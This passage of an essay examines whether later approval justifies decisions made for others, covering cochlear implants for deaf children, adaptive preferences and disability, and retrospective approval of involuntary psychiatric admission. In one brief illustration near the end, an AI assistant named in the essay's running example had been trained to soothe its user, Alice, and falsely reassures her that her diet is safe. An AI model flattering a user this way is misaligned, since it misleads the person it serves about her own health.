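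In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) acknowledges some practical objections, such as the need for surgery and the limits of the hearing that implants provide, and sets them aside by asking about a "safe and full cure". Such a cure became a little less hypothetical in April 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first gene therapy for a genetic form of deafness. The therapy treats a cause of deafness that affects only about 50 newborns a year in the United States. The trial enrolled 24 children and teenagers, and hearing improved in 16 of the 20 whose results the investigators could evaluate. It had no control group, and continued approval may depend on whether the improvement lasts.

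The National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026), published two weeks later, opposes any use of gene therapy to alter hearing status. It describes Deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority whose difficulties come from barriers in society, and it compares the elimination of deaf traits to eugenics. Harman's argument does not rebut these objections, because none of them depends on the premise that deaf adults are glad to be deaf. Not all Deaf people share the association's position. Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard of hearing students in Washington, says that its community holds a range of views and that some families may find the therapy a meaningful option. It insists that families should decide freely and with full information.

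### Comparing every future

Howard's main objection is that Stevie's parents consider only one possible future in their reasoning. She illustrates the danger with a supposedly true story from the journalist A. J. Liebling, in which an old clown from the Fratellini family went on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. The clown said that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that he blessed his father for it, but that people now might disapprove of such a thing.

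The father could have predicted this gratitude, perhaps from his own experience, and reasoned just as Stevie's parents do. But hardly anyone would accept that reasoning as a justification for breaking a child's legs.

One response is to disregard any approval that the decision itself produced. Howard discusses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock treatment to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. Rawls thought the patient's later approval would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard agrees that the approval would be irrelevant if the treatment had simply implanted it, but she thinks Rawls goes too far. A child made to take piano lessons may come to love music because of them, and may have excellent reasons for loving it. Everybody's values have causes, and parents rightly influence their children's values all the time.

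Howard's *all-futures test* still uses the child's later judgment, but considers it under every option. Parents predict whether the child would approve of each choice after living with it, and whether that approval would be reasonable. If he would be glad of one option and regret the other, that supports the first. An option also gains support if the parents can trust his gladness about it but not his gladness about the alternative. They do not compare how glad he would be under each option, because the choice affects the values he would use to measure this. For decisions on someone else's behalf, the test is meant to identify permissible ways of treating that person, not necessarily the best outcome.

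| Decision | Later judgment if it goes ahead | Later judgment if it doesn't | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper tonight | Glad | Regretful | Work on it |
| Breaking the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has few options left | Glad | Leave his legs alone |
| Giving Stevie an implant | Glad | Glad | None |

Howard and Harman agree about what to do in the case of the paper, but Howard thinks the comparison with the alternative was essential. If the alternative had been an evening with an old friend, Harman would have been glad whichever she chose, and her gladness about the paper would not have shown that working was better. Harman had considered a nearly identical rule, under which people should do whatever they would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. She worried that a person might have an aversion that made it reasonable to regret even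 the right choice, though she left open whether such aversions exist.

The clown's son would be glad whether or not his father broke his legs, so counting approvals would produce a tie. Howard resolves it by distrusting the approval the son would give if his legs were broken. However highly the father values clowning, he has to admit that broken legs would rule out many other lives for his son. The son's gladness might then be an adaptive preference, a way of making the best of a bad situation, and the father could not tell whether it was. This doubt does not arise if he leaves the boy's legs alone.

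Stevie would also be glad either way, but here Howard does not distrust either approval, so the test gives no answer. She stresses that the parents can still choose wrongly. A tie between the predicted approvals does not make the options equally good, so the parents have to decide on other grounds, such as the effect on Stevie's access to language. The test would also give no answer if Stevie would regret both options.

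This tie depends on a judgment about deafness. Howard argues that Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that deafness significantly narrows his options. It makes some goals harder to reach, but where it puts them out of reach, the reason may be that other people have failed to accommodate him. If Harman is right that deafness itself limits a life in important ways, the deaf Stevie's gladness looks more like the clown's, and the test would favour the implant. But if getting the implant meant growing up without sign language, the implanted Stevie's gladness might be the suspect one. So the test can't resolve the dispute between Harman and Howard, because parents need a view on that dispute before they can apply it. (Whether to distrust disabled people's reports of their well-being at all is a further controversy.)

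Leaving out an option can also change the result. An implant with sign language is a different future from an implant without it, and parents who consider only "implant" and "no implant" never compare the two. In practice, many parents hear mainly about one future. *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants* found that parents in Australia relied most often on implant programmes and audiologists. Relatively few consulted deaf adults or deaf organisations, and 60 per cent decided in less than three months.

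### Approval as evidence

Available reports suggest that children tend to approve of whichever life they had. Wheeler, Archbold and Gregory (2007), in *Cochlear Implants*, interviewed 29 British teenagers with implants. None of those who had received one when they were young criticised their parents' decision, and several said they were grateful. But the researchers had invited 128 teenagers, and unhappy ones may have been less willing to take part. In CIICA's *Young Adults with CI Matter* (2024), a survey by an international advocacy network for implant users, 82 of 84 adults who had received implants as children were satisfied with them. The network recruited respondents through its own contacts, and people can be satisfied with an implant without endorsing their parents' choice. By contrast, a deaf writer in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) calls deafness "an overwhelmingly positive part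 of my life", and says that many deaf people speak of "deaf gain" instead of hearing loss.

How much should such approval count? The ratio introduced earlier with Alice and her AI assistant shows how far it should shift the odds that a decision was good:

odds after hearing the approval = odds before × P(approval, given a good decision) ÷ P(approval, given a bad decision)

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose Stevie's parents start out thinking the implant is equally likely to prove a good or a bad decision. Because people become attached to the lives they have had, he has a 95 per cent chance of approving of the decision if it was good and a 90 per cent chance if it was bad. If he approves, the probability that it was good rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

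Suppose the parents could consult someone who knew as much about Stevie's life but whose values the decision had not affected. This judge approves of 80 per cent of good decisions and 20 per cent of bad ones. The judge's approval would raise the probability that the decision was good to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20), which is 80 per cent. Stevie is more likely than the judge to approve of a good decision, but his approval is much weaker evidence because he would probably have approved of a bad one too.

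With these figures, a complaint from Stevie would be more informative than his approval. He would complain about 5 per cent of good decisions and 10 per cent of bad ones, so a complaint would lower the probability that the decision was good from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

A large number of approvals can make up for the weakness of each only if people are more likely to approve of good decisions than bad ones. If the figures were exactly right, and each approval were independent evidence about the same kind of decision, 26 of them would provide slightly more support than one from the unaffected judge. But if the chance of approval were 95 per cent for good and bad decisions alike, even a thousand approvals would provide no support. A survey can show how many people with implants are satisfied, but to learn how many would be satisfied if the decision had been bad for them, researchers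 need some other way of telling which decisions were bad.

An unaffected judge may be hard to find, since hearing doctors and deaf adults have each lived only one of the two lives being compared. Harman suggests asking people *why* they are glad. If someone's main reason is that she would otherwise have been a different person, her gladness is weak evidence of which life is better. Her testimony deserves more trust if she has weighed the good and bad in her life against the alternative. The writer in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives reasons of this second kind. She says deafness made her better at solving problems and more empathetic as a parent, and she acknowledges the barriers she faces. The teenagers whom Wheeler and colleagues interviewed also gave specific reasons. Two-thirds said the implant helped them understand lessons, but many had trouble in noisy places and ten worried about the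 device breaking down.

Parents can learn more from these answers than from a count of who is glad. But the reasons people give may still reflect their upbringing. Someone who grew up signing may regard sign language as one of the best things in her life, while someone who grew up without it may never think of its absence as a loss.

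## People who have adapted to deprivation or disability

In the cases so far, the earlier judgment has had the clear advantage that the decision has not yet influenced it. But a person's circumstances may have shaped that judgment long before. People who have had few options all their lives may stop wanting more, or never start, and may then sincerely turn down a real improvement.

The usual illustration is a fable in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them and declares that they are too green. La Fontaine ends his version by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the story to object to utilitarianism in *Sour grapes*, the title chapter of his 1983 book. If policy aims to satisfy people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because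 he was convinced that he would never get any. Elster argues that the fox's preference can therefore hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

An invented example shows the circularity. A fox who can reach some grapes values them at 10, and a crow values them at 4, so a planner who wants to maximise satisfaction should give them to the fox. Then someone fences off the vine. A year later the fox values the grapes at 0, so by the same rule the planner should give them to the crow. If the planner asks the fox whether to take the fence down, the fox will say not to bother. He makes this judgment before the decision, but the fence has already distorted it.

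Elster objects to only some of the cases in which people come to want what they can have. The fox changes without noticing, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. In what Elster calls *character planning*, a person deliberately changes her own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it, without telling herself that running was never any fun. Elster opens the chapter by quoting the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarks that the fox's line would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes.

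Unconscious adaptation and deliberate character planning can look alike from the outside, but Elster's book offers several ways to tell them apart. People who adapt without realizing it tend to disparage what they cannot have, while people who plan their characters tend to think more highly of what they can have. Freedom is another clue, because lack of opportunity cannot explain someone's indifference to something she could easily have. Elster also separates adaptation from learning by asking whether the change reverses. A villager who moves to town and comes to prefer it may have learned something about towns. If he moves back and promptly prefers the village again, he has probably just adapted to where he lives.

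The clue about freedom can rule out adaptation only for people who have the option. A woman whose government forbids her to travel may have no wish to travel, but nobody can tell from her preferences alone whether she would have wanted to without the ban.

### Contentment without enough to eat

The economist Amartya Sen saw the same problem in the way governments measure welfare. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a survey of people living near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows in that society generally had less food and medical care than men, and Sen thought they reported better health because they had learned to expect less.

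A government that relied on those answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this kind of adaptation as a reason not to measure well-being by satisfaction alone. Sen looks instead at people's *capabilities*, or what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely.

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed this approach with him, describes severely malnourished women in a desert district of Andhra Pradesh, India, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001). The women also had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they knew no other way to live. Unlike Elster's fox, which had once wanted the grapes, these women had no preference from before they adapted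 that an adviser could consult. Nussbaum proposes that a government should secure a list of central capabilities, including health and education, for every citizen, whether or not she now asks for them. Citizens remain free not to use them.

This is a serious problem for the both-times test. Suppose one of these women hears about a free literacy class, sees no point in it, stays at home and remains content. Her decision passes the test because she endorses it before and after. If a relative had talked her into going, she might have been delighted with the result, but the decision to go would fail because she would have refused beforehand. The test protects Pettigrew's childless woman from a meddling government, but it also counts against anyone who wants to remedy these women's lack of schooling.

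Howard's all-futures test does better. The woman would be content in either future, but we should distrust her contentment without schooling, because a woman who can read can still do nearly everything she did before. As with Stevie's implant, though, this judgment relies on a view about which life offers more options, and the woman may not share that view.

### Reasonable bargains

Outsiders can misjudge why someone accepts deprivation. An observer may decide that a wife who eats last and least has come to believe she is inferior. That may be true, or she may have worked out that quarrelling over rice would hurt her more than the extra rice would help, in a household she can't afford to leave. In that case a class on self-esteem would insult her, whereas a wage of her own would help.

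Serene Khader takes this possibility seriously in her 2011 book. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants a concept of adaptive preference that does not call oppressed people's autonomy into question. She treats them as agents who make reasonable choices among the few options they have, and she objects to Western feminist work, including Nussbaum's, that in her view portrays women as mere victims of backward cultures. Khader thinks an adaptive preference is bad because it does not lead to a flourishing life. She defines it as a preference that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up after reflection and under better conditions.

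The last part appeals to a later judgment, so it faces the familiar objection that almost any preference will disappear under *some* new conditions, including ones an intervener designs for that purpose. Khader can reply that the new conditions must be better by a standard that does not depend on what the woman ends up wanting, so she needs an account of flourishing as well as a prediction of what the woman will want. She also asks outsiders to treat their conclusions cautiously, as suspicions to discuss with the woman, since she may know how the preference helps her.

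There is also a more general argument for accepting adapted preferences. Nearly everyone's tastes depend on what was available. People love the food they grew up with and become attached to careers they entered by accident, and others don't usually fault them for it. Someone who keeps wanting what she can't have may gain only frustration. On this view, a preference deserves the benefit of the doubt, and the person who has it should be the one to judge it. If she still endorses it after considering how she came to have it, it is as good a guide to action as any other.

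This seems right about food and careers. It is less convincing about a man who keeps his ambitions small to avoid disappointment, because he may stand by that policy and still be wasting his talents. It is also hard to say how much thought the appraisal requires. People would endorse practically any of their preferences after a moment's reflection, but nobody has full information about every alternative. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh might have endorsed their preferences the day before the meeting and disowned them afterwards.

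### Disability from outside and inside

Disabled people often hear that their own satisfaction is of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016), until fairly recently most philosophical discussions of well-being simply treated disabilities as conditions that reduced it. Many disabled people disagree, and the difference can be very large.

Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, surveyed 233 emergency care nurses, technicians and doctors who treated such injuries. Only 18 per cent imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of a comparison group who had such injuries were glad to be alive. The comparison leaves out patients who died, and people in despair may be less likely to answer surveys, but these are unlikely to explain all of the 74-point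 gap.

Patients may rate their lives higher than healthy people expect because they adapt to their injuries and healthy people fail to foresee this. A healthy person asked to imagine paralysis thinks about stairs and hospitals and forgets that most of life will still consist of friends, work and television. The two groups may also use the rating scale differently. A patient who calls her life "good" may mean good for someone in her condition. Patients may also have lowered their standards, or the disability may not be as bad as outsiders think.

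Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to separate some of these. They matched 49 patients with kidney failure who depended on regular dialysis, a treatment in which a machine filters the blood, with 49 healthy people. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that asked them to record their mood many times a day. This avoids asking people to judge their lives as a whole, which is the kind of judgment a shift in standards is likely to distort most. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy. With 49 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the healthy people expected.

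That supports the first explanation, at least for mood, but it doesn't show that patients lose nothing by being on dialysis. A patient can be cheerful most of the day and still badly want a new kidney, and good mood among people on the waiting list would not justify cancelling a transplant programme.

*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared how current and former patients rated life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen, sometimes temporary, through which waste leaves the body. Former patients gave life with a colostomy a lower rating than current patients did. Perhaps the former patients had forgotten how well they managed, or perhaps the current patients were making the best of it. Either way, having lived both with and without a colostomy did not make people neutral between the two, since their ratings varied with the life they were living when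 asked.

Elizabeth Barnes, the best-known philosophical critic of the charge that disabled people are like the fox, first took it up in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). *Precis of The Minority Body* summarises her mature view. She defends what she calls the *mere-difference* view, that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. She accepts that a disability can be bad for a particular person in combination with other things, and that some aspects of disability would be harmful even in a much more inclusive society. When disabled people say they value being disabled, she argues, others are mostly not justified in calling this an adaptive preference. She considers dismissing their word on that basis a *testimonial injustice*, which means giving someone's word less weight than it deserves because of who they are.

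A critic who calls someone's satisfaction adaptive must already know that the person has settled for something worse. There is independent evidence of this for the fox, because the grapes really are ripe, and for the widows near Calcutta, because a doctor can weigh them and test their blood without asking whether they feel deprived. With many disabilities, whether the life is worse is itself disputed, so a critic who calls the satisfaction adaptive has assumed the conclusion. The critic can point to real losses, such as pain or a shorter life, and for some conditions these are considerable. But then the argument rests on those losses, and calling the person's contentment adaptive adds nothing to it.

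Barnes also gives a reason to distrust the judgment of people who are not disabled, or not yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience, she observes that society offers disabled people the ready-made role of "brave inspiration" but not that of someone thriving in an unconventional body. A person who has just learned that she will lose the use of her legs has to imagine her future from these limited portrayals. If she judges beforehand that such a life would not be worth living, her judgment may be about as reliable as that of the emergency staff.

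Disabled people may still be wrong about their own lives. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, considers the two most common accounts of what is wrong with adaptive preferences, that they lack autonomy and that they reduce well-being. Stramondo argues that neither supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts disabled people's assessments. Anyone alleging distortion would have to show it for each particular preference.

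Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, weighs the injustice of mistrusting disabled people against the risk that trusting them will hide other injustices. One way to reduce this tension is to separate whether a person's life is going well from whether she is treated justly. For example, a wheelchair user might stop wanting to go into town because the buses have steps. She may be right that her days at home are good, and nobody should tell her that she is secretly miserable, but her contentment does not excuse the bus company for running buses she can't board.

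### When power produces the acceptance

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), sets out a principle for cases in which someone tries to use people's contentment as an excuse. Under what he calls the *critical theory principle*, people's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power does not count if that power itself produced the acceptance. Williams thinks the principle is sound and that the difficulty is deciding what "produced by" means.

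Williams sets this out more fully in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. He considers a society where one group has more power than another and the weaker group mostly believes a story that is supposed to justify this, though its members may grumble. If the basic cause of their belief is the stronger group's power, the belief does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. This applies even when the stronger group also believes the story, which is the case that interests Williams most.

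A critic can use the principle without first winning an argument about what a flourishing life contains, which is an advantage over Nussbaum's and Khader's approaches. But the critic has to establish what caused the belief. Pointing out that the story suits the powerful isn't enough, because many true beliefs suit somebody. There is also the old objection that a belief's origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

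Education makes both problems acute. Children mostly go to school because adults make them. Williams observes that the compulsion stops mattering if the teacher is good, but only because the teacher has replaced it with other powers of persuasion. He calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". When adults are grateful for their schooling, their gratitude is therefore partly a product of the power that put them in the classroom. But a principle that discounted every belief with such a history would also discount well-founded beliefs, such as the multiplication tables children learn at school.

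Williams therefore reframes the principle as a question about whether the people who hold the belief would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines them starting with the belief that the social order is just, then noticing that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group trained them to. Next they see that their instructors have the authority to teach it only if the order is in fact just. Finally, they realise that they can explain why the instructors believe in their own authority without assuming that the order is just. The belief then has no support except the power of the people who benefit from it.

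The same reasoning gives little cause to doubt geography lessons. A teacher has no obvious reason to tell children that Lima is in Peru unless it is likely to be true, and the lesson suggests other ways to check. Someone who discovers that she learned to read under compulsion will not stop reading or conclude that it is useless. But schools also teach children that their country's institutions deserve respect, and the state has an obvious interest in their believing it. The question therefore has to be asked of each lesson separately, since a grateful former pupil may be right about arithmetic but wrong about her country's institutions.

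Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a ban on circular reasoning, in which people trust a source because it has taught them to trust it. He argues that this makes the principle a poor test for domination, which is what Williams wanted it to detect. People may accept a government because they identify with it, and they may identify with it because of how it uses its power over others. Their acceptance is then a by-product of power, but nobody has coerced them. Aytac would call this bias. The distinction between bias and domination is important for a theory of legitimate government, but it matters less when deciding how much weight to give someone's approval, because bias is also a reason to give it less.

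Williams himself raises a deeper difficulty about which beliefs people should reason from when they ask the question. If they use only the beliefs they already have, they will keep nearly all of them. If they borrow an outsider's beliefs, the question adds little to the outsider's criticism. He suggests that they start from their own beliefs and revise them as the criticism proceeds. He adds that an outside influence often starts the process, as the government programme did in Andhra Pradesh. But that influence is also a form of power, so people should be able to ask the same question about what they learned from it.

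The question does at least separate cases that look identical in a satisfaction survey. If a widow's relatives taught her that widows need little food, and ate what she left, she has reason to give up that belief once she learns how she got it. A dialysis patient who learns that people's moods usually recover has no reason to give up anything, because nobody arranged his good mood to justify putting him on dialysis.

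It works less well on love. In Pettigrew's Happy Parent case, the woman might find out years later that the government had nudged her into adopting because it wanted more taxpayers. She could well stop believing that it had acted for her sake, but she would still love the child, because that love never depended on what the government told her. A similar discovery could undermine only part of Alice's contentment with her AI assistant. Once she knows that training rewarded the assistant for soothing her, its reassurance gives her no reason to think that her diet is safe, but she may still want the burger.

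## Psychiatric patients asked afterwards about forced treatment

In most countries, doctors can keep someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will, usually because the person has a mental illness and is a danger to themselves or others. The patient's refusal is a judgment made before treatment, but the doctors believe that illness has already distorted it. They expect the patient to see things differently after recovering.

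In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone used this expectation to justify forced treatment. Under his "thank you" theory, doctors may force treatment on a patient who would be grateful for it once recovered. *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal, says that few things reassure psychiatrists who use this power more than a grateful patient. The theory predicts that patients will be grateful once they recover, and researchers have tested this by asking them.

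### How many approve

The psychiatrist Stefan Priebe led two of the largest studies. One recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005. Interviewers asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), one month and three months afterwards. The researchers counted any score above 5 as approval. After one month 55 per cent approved, and after three months 63 per cent did. At three months 11 per cent chose the neutral 5, and about 27 per cent thought the admission more wrong than right.

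The results behind these averages differ greatly between countries. The table's last column shows how many of seven legal safeguards, such as guaranteed legal support or a court decision, the researchers found in each country's law.

| Country | Approved after one month | Approved after three months | Legal safeguards, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 86% | 3 |
| Germany | 64% | 70% | 7 |
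| Slovakia | 67% | 69% | 5 |
| England | 47% | 54% | 1 |
| Lithuania | 39% | 51% | 3 |
| Sweden | 58% | 46% | 5 |

The results from Germany and England suggest that patients think better of an admission when the law protects them, but those from Italy and Sweden do not fit this pattern, though the Swedish figure for three months comes from only 54 people. Differences in diagnosis, sex and living situation did not explain the variation either. If patients approved simply because they had recovered and could see that their admission was necessary, approval should not differ this much between Naples and Örebro, unless doctors in some places admit many more people unnecessarily. Patients may also be judging how the staff treated them, or using the scale differently.

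Priebe's English study covered 22 hospitals and followed patients for a year. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to an interview and 396 took part again at the end, when only 40 per cent of them, about 158 people, thought their admission justified. If all the eligible patients missing from the final interviews disapproved, the true share would be 10 per cent, and if they all approved, it would be 85 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, though the researchers thought the true figure might be even lower than 40 per cent. The European study also enrolled only half of the eligible patients, and it had lost about a third of those by three months.

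Patients' answers also depend on when they are interviewed, and Stone's theory doesn't specify when they have to be grateful. In 20 of the English hospitals, 45 per cent of patients approved after one month and 50 per cent after three. Across the whole study, 40 per cent approved at one year. Dropout may explain some of that fall, but it is a less likely explanation in a smaller study that re-interviewed 84 per cent of its participants a year after discharge. The share who thought their admission necessary had dropped from 72 to 60 per cent, and most of those who changed their minds had turned against it.

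### Why a patient might approve

The explanation most favourable to psychiatry is that patients approve afterwards because they have recovered their judgment. Christina Katsakou and colleagues found that patients who thought their admission right often said they couldn't recognise that they needed help when they were acutely unwell. Owen and colleagues (2009), in *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity*, report that patients who regained the capacity to make decisions about treatment were more likely to approve than those who did not. In the English study, the patients who had been coping worst at admission were more likely to approve a year later, which fits the idea that approval depended on how much they had needed help.

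For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and re-interviewed about 60 per cent of them some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Of 198 who had said they did need it, only 9 changed their minds. But the sample included voluntary patients, and among the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61 per cent still denied it.

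The patients' other answers hardly changed. They reported as much coercion as before, rated the admission process as no fairer and felt no better about it. Gardner and colleagues therefore think "thank you" is a misleading name for the theory, because people can believe an ordeal did them good without feeling grateful to whoever forced them through it. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar gap in South Africa. At discharge, two-thirds of patients recognised that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about the admission.

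If gratitude usually came with time, patients' accounts should also become more favourable once the admission is over. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 291 interview-based and other qualitative studies. At least one patient described a bad experience of coercion in 279 of them, and at least one described a good experience in 167. Among studies of involuntary admission, those that asked patients afterwards reported good experiences only slightly more often than those that asked during the stay. The comparison is crude, because a study counted as reporting good experiences if a single patient described one, but it does not support the theory that gratitude comes with time.

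Patients may also say what they think the staff want to hear, especially if they hope to go home. Half of the European patients were still in hospital at one month, but only 14 per cent were at three. If pressure from staff had produced most of the approval, approval should have fallen as people left, but it rose. Some may still have feared another admission. Gardner and colleagues tried to rule this out by using interviewers who did not work on the wards and by promising confidentiality. The stable answers about coercion are better evidence, because patients who were trying to please, or were simply in a better mood, would probably have reported less coercion too.

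The remaining explanation is that treatment changed patients' values so that it now looks right to them, as a self-ratifying recommendation does. None of these studies tried to measure that. It is implausible that treatment reliably produces approval, because so many patients still disapproved. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) compared patients whom staff had medicated by force with the rest, using data from ten of the European countries. Of the forcibly medicated patients, 57.7 per cent approved of their admission, against 64.6 per cent of the others. If medication made people agreeable, we might expect the opposite, though many of the others probably took similar drugs without being forced.

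Neither finding shows that the patients who do approve are right. As the calculation about Stevie's implant showed, approval is evidence of a good decision only if it is less likely after a bad one, and Gardner and colleagues could not tell which admissions had been mistakes. None of these researchers followed similar people whom doctors had considered admitting but left at home. Howard's all-futures test would require that comparison, and some of those people might be grateful too.

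### Whether later consent is consent

Even if 95 per cent of patients later approved of their forced treatment, it would be unclear whether their approval justified the original decision. Philosophers first discussed this question in relation to children. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (1971) described parents who restrict a child as betting that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restriction. He called the child's later approval *future-oriented consent*.

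Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, bases a general theory of paternalism on consent. Under this theory, people may coerce someone for that person's own good if the person consents, even afterwards, or would consent if asked or on learning some relevant fact. Carter excludes consent that the intervention itself produced, so that brainwashing doesn't count as justified.

That exclusion is hard to state precisely. A patient who recovers because of an injection and then approves of it would not have approved without the injection, so a strict reading would exclude the patients Stone had in mind. A looser reading would exclude only approval that the treatment produced in the wrong way, but that requires specifying which ways are wrong.

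Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that objections to later consent apply equally to consent given in advance. For example, people may remember an ordeal too fondly, but they may also be too hopeful about one beforehand. Brainwashing can produce either kind of consent, yet nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless. If someone had an opinion before being brainwashed, Chwang gives that opinion more weight. A child raised in a cult had no earlier opinion, so he asks whether the later consent came from the person's own reasoning or from a process that bypassed it. A pedestrian whom a stranger drags back from an unsafe bridge can still reason for himself about whether he minds.

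Chwang leaves others to work out which causes are acceptable, and forced medication is an awkward case for them. An antipsychotic drug seems to bypass reason, because it changes what a patient believes without any argument. But doctors give it to people whose reasoning has failed, in the hope of restoring it.

Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad he did it and still demand compensation for your belongings. In Chwang's view, consenting means not minding, in the sense that you give up any such claim.

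Stone's theory depends on patients being grateful, and Chwang's depends on their having no complaint, but the surveys mostly asked whether the admission was right or necessary. A patient could sincerely say yes and still intend to sue the hospital. The people in Gardner's study who still felt coerced may have held a similarly mixed view.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, makes a more modest claim. He argues that later approval doesn't cancel a patient's earlier refusal, but if enough patients come to approve, it may show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. Because he treats approval as evidence about a policy, not every patient has to approve. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* goes further and denies that later consent is necessary. If the man on the bridge condemns his rescuer, the rescue was still justified, provided nobody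 could have known he would object, but his objection makes it wrong to do the same again.

That last point is useful in psychiatry because many patients come back. Seven in ten of the European patients had been in hospital before. A patient who looks back angrily on forced medication gives the doctors a reason to try something else next time, whether or not forcing it was right the first time.

### Restoring and replacing

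As Howard noted, Rawls thought that later approval could not justify forcibly replacing someone's beliefs. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines two people of sound mind who are each converted against their wishes to the other's religion or philosophy, and who then hold it sincerely. He permits paternalism only when a person's reason or will has evidently failed, and he wants any intervention to follow the person's own more permanent aims where others know them.

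So the converts' sincerity is irrelevant, because nothing was wrong with their judgment and the process merely replaced it. A psychiatrist can reply that treatment *restores* a patient's judgment. The obvious check is whether the patient again wants what they wanted before the illness. For example, a bank manager might become convinced that her neighbours are poisoning her and stop eating, then no longer believe it three weeks after treatment begins. Saying that her judgment has returned doesn't require a theory of how she ought to live.

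Anorexia is a harder case because a woman who has put thinness ahead of her health since she was twelve has no adult values from before the illness to return to. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young patients later express gratitude for compulsory treatment, and that some writers make anorexia an exception to the usual rule that such gratitude does not justify paternalism. A patient might be grateful because she has got her own judgment back or because she has adopted her doctors' view of how much health matters, and her gratitude doesn't show which.

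To avoid judging a patient's values, doctors can assess how she decides instead of what she decides. She has decision-making capacity, roughly, if she can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. In principle she may then refuse a treatment that everyone else thinks she should accept. But an assessor has to decide whether she is weighing the risk of death. If she can state the risk accurately but still refuses food, an assessor who says she isn't weighing it may be relying on his own view of how much death should matter.

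The circularity is plainer with *insight*, the psychiatric term for a patient's awareness of being ill. The South African study found that patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased about their admission. But the questionnaire that measured insight also recorded whether patients recognised that they had needed hospital, so approving of the admission raised their scores. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought the admission had been fully necessary. Their doctors had seen psychosis, but the patients described themselves at the time as angry, stressed or entirely well. A psychiatrist may be right to explain this as continuing illness, but if disagreement always counts as a symptom, it can never count as evidence against the "thank you" theory.

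Distinguishing between restoring a patient's judgment and replacing it probably requires relying on some values, but they need not be controversial. Almost anyone, whatever they care about, benefits from being able to remember yesterday's conversation or notice that a prediction has failed. If treatment brings back abilities like these, doctors can recognise the recovery even if the patient concludes that they were wrong to admit her. But if the only sign of recovery is that she now agrees with the staff, Williams's suspicion of acceptance produced by power applies to her approval.

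### Binding the later self

Some patients would rather decide about forced treatment in advance. A *self-binding directive* records a person's consent, given while well, to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, it remains in force if the patient objects during a crisis it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives.

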